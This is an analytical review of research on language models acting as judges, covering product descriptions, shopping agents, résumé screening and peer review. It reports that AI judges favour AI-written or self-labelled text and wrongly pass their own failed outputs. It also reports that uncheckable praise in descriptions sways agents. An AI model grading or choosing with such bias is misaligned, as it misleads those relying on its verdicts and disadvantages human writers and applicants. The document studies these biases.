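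Most judges' actual habits were weaker than this. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time and GPT-4 picked the first film 73% of the time, while Qwen picked the first paper only 40% of the time. For GPT-3.5 on products, the article gives about 69% in its text but 47% in its table. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 80% in the example, because a judge that goes by content also picks the first option about half the time. A judge that picks the first option 73% of the time overall is going by position in about 46% of cases, if it always picks the first option in those cases.

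Żatuchin measured the effect of position more directly in the 27 runs that recorded it. Position decided a pair if the judge picked the same position, rather than the same text, when the order was swapped. This happened in 40% of pairs in the median run, with a range from 8% to 84%. The effect can also change quickly. In two runs on the same day, with the same writer and prompts, GPT-3.5 picked the first film summary 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

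Laurito and colleagues say that correcting for position could make the bias look stronger for some models. That is true if position overrides a preference the judge would otherwise have followed. But a judge may also choose by position because it has little or no preference between the texts. In that case, there is no underlying preference for the correction to reveal, and 58% is the better summary of how often AI text wins.

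### Whether each model favours its own writing

The same five models wrote and judged the AI text, so the data can show whether each model prefers its own text to that of other models, a narrower tendency than AI–AI bias called self-preference. Żatuchin compared the combinations in which a model judged its own text with all the others. For products, the AI text won 78.8% of the time when the judge had written it and 77.5% when another model had. The corresponding rates were 60.5% and 61.5% for papers, and 67.4% and 62.0% for films.

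Overall, a model's own text had an advantage of 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Żatuchin reassigned the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways, so that the text counted as a judge's own was usually another model's, and 17 of those arrangements produced an advantage at least as large. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true advantage of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should bear this in mind.

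The result suggests that a seller could use one model to write a description that would do well with AI judges from several companies. The experiment cannot show why the judges share this preference.

### Identity or style

Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on studies of discrimination in hiring. In one, researchers sent Swedish employers identical applications under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the responses was due to the name. Laurito and colleagues also describe their experiment as a test of discrimination by identity, but they gave the judges no names or labels, and the whole text differed between the human and AI versions. A model could therefore favour one version without detecting whether a human or an AI wrote it.

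Yu and colleagues criticised the study in a letter to PNAS, and Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al*. Yu and colleagues objected, among other things, that language models may simply have learned to communicate in ways that work well on people. Kulveit and colleagues replied that they had used human raters for this reason, and that the models favoured AI text more than the raters did. They added that if AI text is "effective" only with AI judges, that is the risk they set out to study. They also pointed out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics put a lot of work into abstracts. This makes the human texts a realistic comparison, though it doesn't show that they were as good as the AI versions.

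The other dispute was over the word "identity". Kulveit and colleagues defend it as useful for understanding the design and its implications. But they also accept another description, in which the judges respond to regular features of AI style and a halo effect makes the product seem better. They argue that the judges would still be making a mistake, because an advertisement's style is not evidence about the product, and that human writers would still lose out.

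The experiment is better described as measuring a preference for style than for authorship, because a person who asks GPT-4 to write an advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI agent that writes its own. When models do receive information about authorship, they may be less likely to choose a text labeled as AI-written. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes a test of literary writing in which 13 models chose the AI-generated text 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels were reversed, so that the AI text appeared to be human.

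A writer's identity could still matter indirectly. Laurito and colleagues suggest that some human texts may contain signs of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that models may choose texts less often because of these signs. AI text would then have an advantage because it lacks them. The experiment did not test this, but one way to do so would be to compare texts by human writers from different groups.

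### The "gate tax"

If AI judges favour AI-written text, people may have to use AI just to be considered. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax". Suppose two sellers offer the same rucksack to buyers who all rely on an AI judge that picks the AI description 89% of the time. If only one seller pays for AI writing, that seller will make 89% of the sales. If both pay, each will make half the sales, as they would if neither had paid, but both will have spent money on the service. A seller who cannot pay for the service, or does not know how to use it, will make only 11% of the sales when the other seller uses it.

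Laurito and colleagues expect the tax to widen existing divides, because access to the best models depends on money, skills and social connections. They also describe a more speculative future in which companies keep their best models to themselves and AI agents trade mostly with one another, leaving people who work without AI at the margins. They argue that buyers who discriminate for no good reason can persist in markets with enough friction, although economists have argued that competition should eventually drive such buyers out. The effects of this bias can also add up, they say, as people who lose one opportunity have fewer resources for the next.

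The argument depends first on businesses and consumers letting AI systems choose for them, or at least shortlist the options. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Many of these people probably still read the options and chose for themselves, so the figures are an upper limit on how many purchases an AI system decided.

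The argument also requires that good AI writing be expensive or hard to get. By OpenAI's own figures, more than 90% of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay for it, so basic access is cheap in many countries. The tax would be substantial only if AI judges preferred text from the best paid models to text from free ones. The judges chose GPT-4's text over human text more often than they chose GPT-3.5's, which is weak evidence for such a preference. But Laurito and colleagues never compared two AI descriptions directly, and the difference between those two models is a poor guide to the difference between today's free and paid services.

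Finally, the wording has to make a difference even when the options also differ in price and quality. Laurito and colleagues' product test compared descriptions of the same item, which gave wording more influence than it would have in a shop.

### Shopping agents in a simulated marketplace

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic test, a mock online shop that shows an AI agent eight competing products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges to estimate how much each affected the agent's choice. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025.

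Features other than the description had large effects on which products agents chose. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised the rate to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. Adding 0.1 to its star rating raised the rate to between 15% and 20%, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was at the bottom right and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

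The researchers then tested what a seller could gain from a new description. They picked one product in each category and gave a second model a screenshot of the shop, the product's features and all the competitors' market shares. The model suggested changes to the description that would appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The agent then shopped another 200 times with only the description changed.

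On average, the product's market share rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. The change was not statistically significant in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and agent. A few gains were very large, including 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini and 21.8 for a mousepad with GPT-4.1.

Allouah and colleagues did not compare human with AI authorship, although MediaCat's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds* describes their test as replacing human-written text with AI-generated text. They took the original listings from public information on Amazon, and the rewriting model had information about competitors that an ordinary copywriter might not have. They also had no human comparison group, so people might have liked the new descriptions just as much. The test is still useful for judging the gate tax because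 it shows that a tailored rewrite often achieves little when products also differ in price, rating and position.

Another possibility is that agents respond to sales language, whoever writes it. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests this with software tools, such as weather services, that an agent selects by reading their descriptions. Adding several phrases of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", raised the share of trials in which agents picked a tool by about 43 percentage points in both models tested. Adding a verifiable specification raised it by no more than that. In an earlier exploratory test, all five models favoured sales copy over a neutral description. If the AI product descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiment contained more praise than the sellers' own, some of the 89% could reflect a preference for praise. People might also find the same praise off-putting and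 choose the AI descriptions less often, which would widen the gap between them and the models.

### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have replicated Laurito and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026. The five models they tested all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin's analysis reuses their data. The size of the bias in current assistants is therefore unknown.

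Results like these can change a good deal in two years. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes experiments from mid-2024 on whether language models trust algorithms or human experts more. When the researchers repeated the experiments in January 2026 with newer models from the same families, the newer models rated the algorithm above the human expert more often and were better at betting on whichever had the stronger record.

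Shopping agents have changed too. Allouah and colleagues revised their study in December 2025, and a poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues shows that the newer tests included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. They report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best option, but a product's position still strongly affects their choices, and a model update can drastically change which products sell. Wadi and Ma found in *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026) that position mainly affects an agent's final choice when the agent is set to do less reasoning. More reasoning might also weaken a preference for AI-written descriptions, but their experiment didn't test the effect of authorship.

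The closest recent evidence concerns fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges and a language model scored unlabelled stories by people and by AI systems. The model gave every AI story a perfect score for originality and several other qualities, including overall creativity, and gave the human stories lower and more varied scores. The human judges did not share this strong preference. However, scoring stories differs from choosing products, and a judge that gives every AI story full marks may be poor at telling good stories from bad ones in general. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports a similar preference when models assess résumés.

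## Why a language model might favour machine-written text

Laurito and colleagues found that language models chose AI-written descriptions more often than people did, but their experiment could not show why. The AI text may be better, or it may be more familiar, meaning that it has low perplexity for the judge. The judge may recognise its own writing or, where the text is labelled, be influenced by the label's information about the author.

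Most of the research on these explanations concerns self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own output. These studies nearly always compare the judge's output with another model's, because AI developers use models to grade models and want to know whether the grades are fair. But a judge can favour AI text over human text without favouring its own over another model's. Suppose GPT-4 compares its own rucksack advert with one by Llama and picks each half the time, but picks either of them over one written by the seller 80% of the time. Evidence that self-preference is small therefore doesn't show whether models favour machine writing.

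### Whether the AI text is better

If AI text is better, a judge that picks it is making the correct choice. Researchers usually check this by asking human readers which text they prefer, and in some recent experiments the readers preferred the AI text.

In one of these experiments, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. On average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality and engagement. The press covered the study widely in August 2026, including in Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). The fullest account is MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

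The researchers labelled every story for readers as written by a person or an AI, sometimes falsely. Readers gave higher ratings to stories they believed were human, whoever had written them. If every story carried both labels equally often, the labels cannot explain the ChatGPT stories' lead. But the study used only three stories from each side, and a different six might have given a different result. In 2024, Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu had found ChatGPT's stories less engaging than human ones, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*.

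Sears and Weisberg also gave 905 people pairs of stories on the same theme and asked which one a person had written. Readers were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another. In the first experiment, about 60% of the answers therefore named the ChatGPT story as the human one.

The best evidence from properly blind comparisons is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate the styles of 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT, or trained it further, on an author's complete works. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and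 AI excerpts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own excerpts.

| Readers and type of AI text | Odds ratio for style | Odds ratio for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted AI | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General readers, prompted AI | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned AI | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers, fine-tuned AI | 16.65 | 5.42 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and higher values favour the AI. These ratios make preferences look larger than they are, because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text. If readers choose the AI text 58% of the time, the odds are 0.58/0.42, or 1.38, for the AI text and 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, for the human text, so the ratio is about 1.9. The trained writers' ratio of 1.87 for fine-tuned AI therefore means they chose the AI text about 58% of the time, a modest preference.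 The general readers' ratio of 5.42 means they chose it about 70% of the time.

Fine-tuning on one novelist's books is unusual, and AI-written product descriptions or web pages are much more likely to come from ordinary prompting. For prompted text, trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, while general readers leaned towards the AI ones on quality. General readers also barely agreed with one another about quality. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the writers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

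Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, appear to have used the same 28 writers and task, so their finding that experts switched to preferring AI text after the model was fine-tuned is not independent confirmation. But they also report the judges' reasons, which help to explain the split between lay judges and experts. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, and often said an excerpt was easier to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, imagery, syntax and the inner lives of characters.

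Whether a model that picks AI prose is biased therefore depends partly on which readers it is meant to serve. A judge that shared the general readers' taste would look biased to a novelist. But quality as people see it cannot explain the AI–AI bias that Laurito and colleagues found, because they counted only the part of the models' preference that their human raters did not share.

### Whether the AI text is more familiar

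Low perplexity is one proposed reason why retrievers rank AI rewrites higher, though pair-by-pair tests gave this explanation little support. In 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri similarly proposed that AI judges favour text that is predictable to them, as their own text tends to be.

Familiarity could explain a preference for AI text in general, even when the judge sees no labels and cannot identify the author. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, so one model's prose may well have low perplexity for another. That would fit Żatuchin's finding that judges favoured their own text over other models' text only slightly, if at all.

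*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues against familiarity as the explanation, using an experiment that contained no AI prose. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were given a list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Each model 30 times picked the 20 constraints it judged most useful for a single story. The same ten models then rated all 300 sets on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had picked each set.

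Each model's choices were recognisable. In 50.7% of cases, a simple classifier identified which model had picked a set by comparing it with the most similar other sets, whereas guessing would have been right 10% of the time. If judges favour what is familiar, they should have given their own sets higher marks.

Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to adjust for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. They estimated the remaining self-preference at +0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to +0.06. Before this adjustment, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average than the others, and Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly, so Kimi may have picked well.

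That figure covers eight judges. The researchers left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 because at least 81% of their ratings fell on two neighbouring scores, which suggests that they could hardly tell the sets apart. With all ten judges, the estimate was +0.181 and statistically significant. Dropping the two judges that produce an effect looks convenient, but the researchers also analysed all ten in a way that let self-preference differ between judges, and that analysis also found no significant average effect. The judges differed a good deal, however, and an average near zero can hide self-preference in some models and its opposite in others.

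The experiment has a large gap as evidence against familiarity, because every constraint came from the same list and so its wording was equally familiar whichever model had picked it. Chae and colleagues show that judges need not favour familiar choices, but they don't test whether judges favour familiar prose, which is what the perplexity account claims. Testing that would require texts of equal quality but varying perplexity, including some unusually predictable ones by people and some unusually surprising ones by models. Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts might be a good place to start. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so researchers could use the fine-tuned excerpts to check whether AI judges still favour machine writing once it has lost its usual style.

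### Whether the judge recognises its own work

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng suggest that one reason models favour their own text is that they recognise it. They had models judge news summaries and found that the better a model was at identifying its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Further training that improved recognition also increased the preference.

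Such a correlation can have other causes. For example, a strong model may prefer its own summaries because they are better. Later researchers therefore looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, so that choosing it had to be a mistake.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this is still not enough. A judge that answered a question wrongly often cannot grade answers to it, much as a student who fails a maths problem may be unable to say which of two other solutions is right. Its vote may be close to a guess. About half of those guesses would go to its own answer, and a researcher who counted them as self-preference would report a lot of it in a model that had none.

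Their remedy is a matched proxy. For each question on which the judge's answer lost to a reference answer, they find another model whose answer also lost to that reference. The judge then compares the proxy's answer with the reference, just as it compared its own. For question x, the difference is

Δ(x) = s(x, own answer, reference) − s(x, proxy's answer, reference)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. The average of Δ(x) over all such questions is the self-preference that remains. If several proxies are available, the researchers average over them. They then divide the average difference by its standard error to test whether it is larger than chance would produce.

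Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge gives its own wrong answer a 45% chance of winning. The older method counts all 45 percentage points as self-preference. If the judge also gives the proxy's wrong answer a 40% chance, only 5 of those points can be due to the answer being its own, so measured self-preference falls by 89%.

The real results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared under the new test. Others quote this figure, but the paper's abstract can be misread as saying that the findings which survive the test contain 89.6% of all self-preference. The average covers 50 combinations of judge and dataset, and including the four news-summary combinations raises it to 93.5%. In absolute terms, the average judge in those 50 combinations gave its own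 inferior answer about a 39% chance of winning, about 5 points more than it gave the proxy's.

The percentage can mislead because it compares the remainder with a very crude baseline. A judge that flipped a coin would score 50% on the older measure and 0 on the new one. The average also combines very different judges. Across all 54 combinations, the difference was positive and statistically significant in 28, but zero or negative in 21, where the judge did not favour its own bad answers over the proxy's. Llama 3.3 70B kept an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and in the Qwen2.5 family the larger models tended to keep more than the smaller ones.

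The most striking reversal came from the summaries used by Panickssery and colleagues, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for another model's. However, GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and its judgments could themselves be biased.

The judge's answer and the matched proxy's answer both come from language models, so subtracting one probability from the other also removes any general preference for AI text. This matters more here than it did to Roytburg and colleagues, because a judge that favoured every machine-written answer over every human one would pass their test. The result is good evidence that recognition has a weaker effect than people thought in 2024, but a rucksack seller can't use it to predict whether a shopping assistant will pass over a description the seller wrote without AI.

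### Self-preference on objective criteria

Recognition may still have some effect. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) looked for self-preference where there is almost no room for taste. Their judges used rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". Others were 5,685 pass-or-fail tests for computer programs, from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Software can check all of these criteria, so the researchers knew when a judge was wrong.

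The researchers measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the text or program had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own output by its average rate for the output of unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 5% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 2.

On the coding tests, eight of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5 and about 6 for OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-oss-120B. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. In a third test, on medical conversations with more subjective criteria, six judges were significantly above 1 and four significantly below it, although the reference there was a majority vote of five models.

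GPT-5's ratio of 20 compares two small numbers of errors, because that judge was right about 97% of the criteria. The ratio may also reflect difficulty. GPT-5's programs fail mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are hard to spot, while weaker models' programs also fail on easy ones. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it again when grading the program, without recognising the program as its own. Pombal and colleagues say that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty and for the judge's overall quality, but the ratios above are not based on matching failures question by question, as Roytburg and colleagues' results are.

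They also found that self-preference was much stronger when the judge chose between two texts than when it checked one text against a rubric, possibly because seeing both makes it easier to pick out its own. An AI system that recommends one of two products is also making a side-by-side choice. A majority vote among judges from five companies reduced the bias but did not remove it, and more reasoning did not help on the IFEval benchmark. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step had inconsistent effects and increased self-preference in some Qwen models.

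Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to remove self-preference by changing a model's internal state. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured its own news summaries over GPT-3.5's whether or not the prompt said who had written them. Warning the model about the bias corrected none of its unjustified votes for itself. The researchers then added a fixed list of numbers to its internal state while it was judging. In the best settings this reversed 97% of the unjustified votes, but the adjusted model was often just voting against itself, as it also reversed between 47% and 93% of the justified ones.

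### Whether the judge reacts to a label

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges who had picked each set of constraints. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of sets that it had scored almost equally without labels. One set in each pair was the judge's own pick and the other was another model's. They then showed the judge each set twice, once described as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the descriptions were false.

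| Who picked the set | Average score with "own" label | Average score with "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points, and who had really picked the set made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own than to sets labelled as another model's. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges both raised the scores of sets labelled as their own and lowered the scores of sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did only the first, and GPT-5.5 did only the second.

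The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the ten models had written and another model had rephrased into a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale and its novelty score by about 0.24, but lowered its feasibility score by about 0.12, so the label does more than make the judge generally more generous.

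Both labels in these experiments name a machine, so they cannot show how a judge would treat the words "written by a person". The best evidence on that is the literary test in *The human-authorship halo*. It used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), a book that retells one trivial incident in 99 ways, alongside GPT-4's versions. When the labels were swapped so that the AI version appeared to be human, models chose it 34.3 percentage points more often. Among 556 people given the same choices, the rise was 13.7 points. In a follow-up, 14 models judged one another's texts, and the human label added 25.8 points on average, whichever model had written the text.

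The 34.3-point gap combines a penalty for the AI label with a bonus for the human one, because reversing the labels changes the label on both texts. If the two effects are equally strong, each is worth about 17 points.

Readers' dislike of the AI label is well established. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, who rated poems and stories lower when they believed a machine had written them. Justin Berg, a co-author, calls the penalty "sticky" in the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, which seems to describe the same research. The researchers tried changing a story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty. However, people's ratings may exaggerate how much the label would change their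 behaviour. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found that an AI label lowered 654 readers' ratings of a story but not the money or effort they would give to finish it.

Language models learn from text written by people, and developers train them further on people's ratings, so the models could easily have picked up this attitude. It is less clear why it should be two and a half times as strong in models as in people. One possible reason is that a label is a short, unambiguous cue in the prompt, whereas the literary merits of a passage are hard to assess. Chae and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2026), who found that AI judges attended more closely to an authorship label than to the content.

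### How both preferences can exist in one model

A model can favour AI prose when it is unlabelled and mark it down when it is labelled, because style and the label can affect its choice in opposite directions. When the text is unlabelled, the model may be responding to clear organisation, confident praise or predictable wording, and need not have identified the text as machine-written. A label adds another cue, with its own associations from training.

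A rough calculation shows how the two might combine. In the literary test, reversing the labels raised the share of choices going to the AI text from 29.8% to 64.1%. The odds of choosing it rose from 0.42 to 1.79, a factor of about 4.2. If correct and reversed labels have equal and opposite effects, adding correct labels to an unlabelled pair should divide the odds by the square root of 4.2, or about 2.05. Laurito and colleagues' judges chose GPT-4's unlabelled product descriptions 89% of the time, which is odds of 8.1. Correct labels would reduce those odds to 3.9, or about 80%. For film summaries, the same calculation lowers the share from 70% to about 53%.

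On these assumptions, honest labels would remove most of the preference for AI film summaries but leave most of the preference for AI product descriptions. Nobody appears to have tested this, and labels might matter less in an advert than in literature, where readers care more about who the author is. Product pages seldom say who or what wrote them, so a shopping assistant rarely has a label to react to. A seller who used a model to write a description would have little reason to say so, since the label would probably undo some of the advantage gained from the style.

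## Screening job applicants, research papers and suspected AI text

Job applicants have as much reason as sellers to keep quiet about using AI. An AI judge may prefer a résumé written by a model, but a recruiter or an AI-text detector may reject it for looking machine-made. Applicants who write without AI can still be rejected for this reason, because people and software sometimes mistake human prose for a model's.

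Many employers suspect they are making this mistake. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports on a survey that included 500 respondents in the UK and Ireland. Of the employers there, 89% believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated. The figure doesn't show how many candidates were rejected this way, and it comes from Greenhouse, a hiring-software company that promotes AI interviews as the solution. But the worry is reasonable, since readers in Sears and Weisberg's experiments did no better than chance, or worse, at telling which of two stories a person had written.

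### Résumés by people and by models

Xu, Li and Jiang tested the opposite danger, that an AI judge passes over human writing, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. They used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before language models were widely used. They replaced only the short summary of the candidate, giving a model the rest of the résumé and asking for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, then compared their own summaries with the human ones, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

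The researchers measure bias as the percentage of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the percentage that went to the human one. GPT-4o scored 98%, meaning it chose its own summary about 99 times in 100. Some of this preference could be due to better writing, so Xu and colleagues used a regression to adjust for length, tone, vocabulary, grammar and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. After the adjustment, six of the nine models had a bias of 67% to 82%, equivalent to choosing their own summary in 83% to 91% of otherwise similar pairs. Mistral 7B had a bias of 28%, and the two smallest Llama models had little or none.

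A regression can adjust only for measured features, and word counts and tone scores are a poor guide to whether a summary would interest an employer. In one of the paper's examples, the human summary starts with the candidate's wish to "obtain a position working in customer service", while GPT-4-turbo's mentions a degree, a second language and high satisfaction ratings. The judges saw only the two summaries, so they got these facts only from the AI version, even though the rest of the résumé contained them. Screening software would normally have the whole document, which might remove some of the AI version's advantage.

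The researchers also asked nine raters, three for each of three models, whether the human or AI summary was better. Each rater judged 30 pairs. All three models consistently chose their own summaries even when the raters preferred the human ones. This is more direct evidence of bias than the regression, although it depends on the taste of very few people.

Many applicants use a chatbot only to tidy up their own drafts. When the models revised the human summaries, the adjusted bias of the same six was 47% to 69%. An applicant who used AI only for polishing would therefore keep much of the advantage.

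Xu and colleagues call all of this self-preference, but most of it seems to be a preference for AI prose in general. When models compared their own summaries with another model's, the adjusted preferences were much smaller and inconsistent. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 percentage points, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's by 18. An applicant might therefore benefit from using AI even without knowing which model the employer uses.

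### From a simulated shortlist to a real one

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting 30 times for each occupation. In each run, a model received a human and an AI version of five candidates' résumés and picked four of the ten for interview. They report that candidates who used the same model as the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in sales and accounting.

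That wording may understate the result, because the chart behind it plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage. If these are percentages of the shortlist, a 60-point gap means that AI résumés took an average of 3.2 of the four places and human résumés took 0.8, so an AI résumé was four times as likely to be shortlisted. A 23-point gap would make it about 1.6 times as likely.

Every human-written résumé in the simulation competed with a copy that differed only in the summary. Real applicants also differ in experience and qualifications, which would often outweigh the wording of a summary. Employers may also filter on keywords or required licences, use a different model, or have a recruiter check the software's choices. The simulation therefore cannot show how many people lose interviews because they wrote their own résumés.

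Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found that AI judges favoured particular writing models much less when they saw the CV as well as the cover letter. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points over the average. When they also saw the CV, the biggest gain was 0.12 points. When they saw only the CV, stronger candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than weaker ones.

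For each job, Pagan and colleagues then gave the 25 weaker candidates letters written by one model and the 25 stronger candidates letters written by another. In the worst pairing, the difference between models pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Adding letters pushed out about two more, even when everyone used the same model.

AI wrote all of these letters. Pagan and colleagues expect applicants who avoid AI to face a larger gap, but they base this on earlier experiments, including the one where the judges saw only summaries. They also argue that poorer applicants lose out, because the small models that people can run free on a laptop scored worst. But most ChatGPT users don't pay either, so applicants without money aren't limited to those models.

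### Two remedies for biased screening

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the bias. In one, they instructed the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the original judge and two small Llama models that had shown little bias.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
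| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote more than halved the bias for all three judges, but the instruction did so only for Llama.

Adding two voters that choose at random would have reduced the bias nearly as much as adding the small models did. The random voters would both pick the AI summary a quarter of the time, both pick the human one a quarter of the time, and split the other half of the time, leaving the decision to the original judge. This would halve the bias, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o, whereas the real panel reduced it to 30%. A model can be unbiased because it judges fairly or because it can barely tell the summaries apart, and the bias figures alone don't show which. An employer would also need to know whether the panel still picked good candidates.

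### Field evidence on hiring

Field studies of AI-written applications have mostly measured decisions by people. *Labor market signals* (2026) describes two field experiments in which AI help improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mainly in standard passages, which influenced recruiters less. When recruiters learned that applicants had used AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, whom Xu and colleagues cite, found that algorithmic help with résumés did increase hiring.

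AI writing can also harm good applicants even when the judge is unbiased. Galdin and Silbert, cited by Pagan and colleagues, analyzed the job site Freelancer.com and concluded that AI-written applications lead employers to hire high-ability workers 19% less often. A strong application used to suggest a strong worker, partly because writing one took effort and skill. Employers learn little from a strong application once anyone can produce one in a minute.

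No published field experiment appears to have tested whether an employer's own AI screener prefers AI-written résumés. Researchers could send matched applications to real vacancies, as in studies of name discrimination, but they would need to know which employers use AI screening and at what stage. In a survey reported by Axios (2026), only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates. Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, so few have time to read them all themselves.

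### AI-written peer reviews

Scientific conferences have a similar problem with volume. Other researchers score and comment on each submitted paper, and the organisers use these reviews to decide which to accept. The detection company Pangram checked all 75,800 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. It labelled 21% of them fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). A similar test labelled nearly all the reviews from 2022 as human. Since chatbots were not yet in wide use, this suggests that false alarms were rare.

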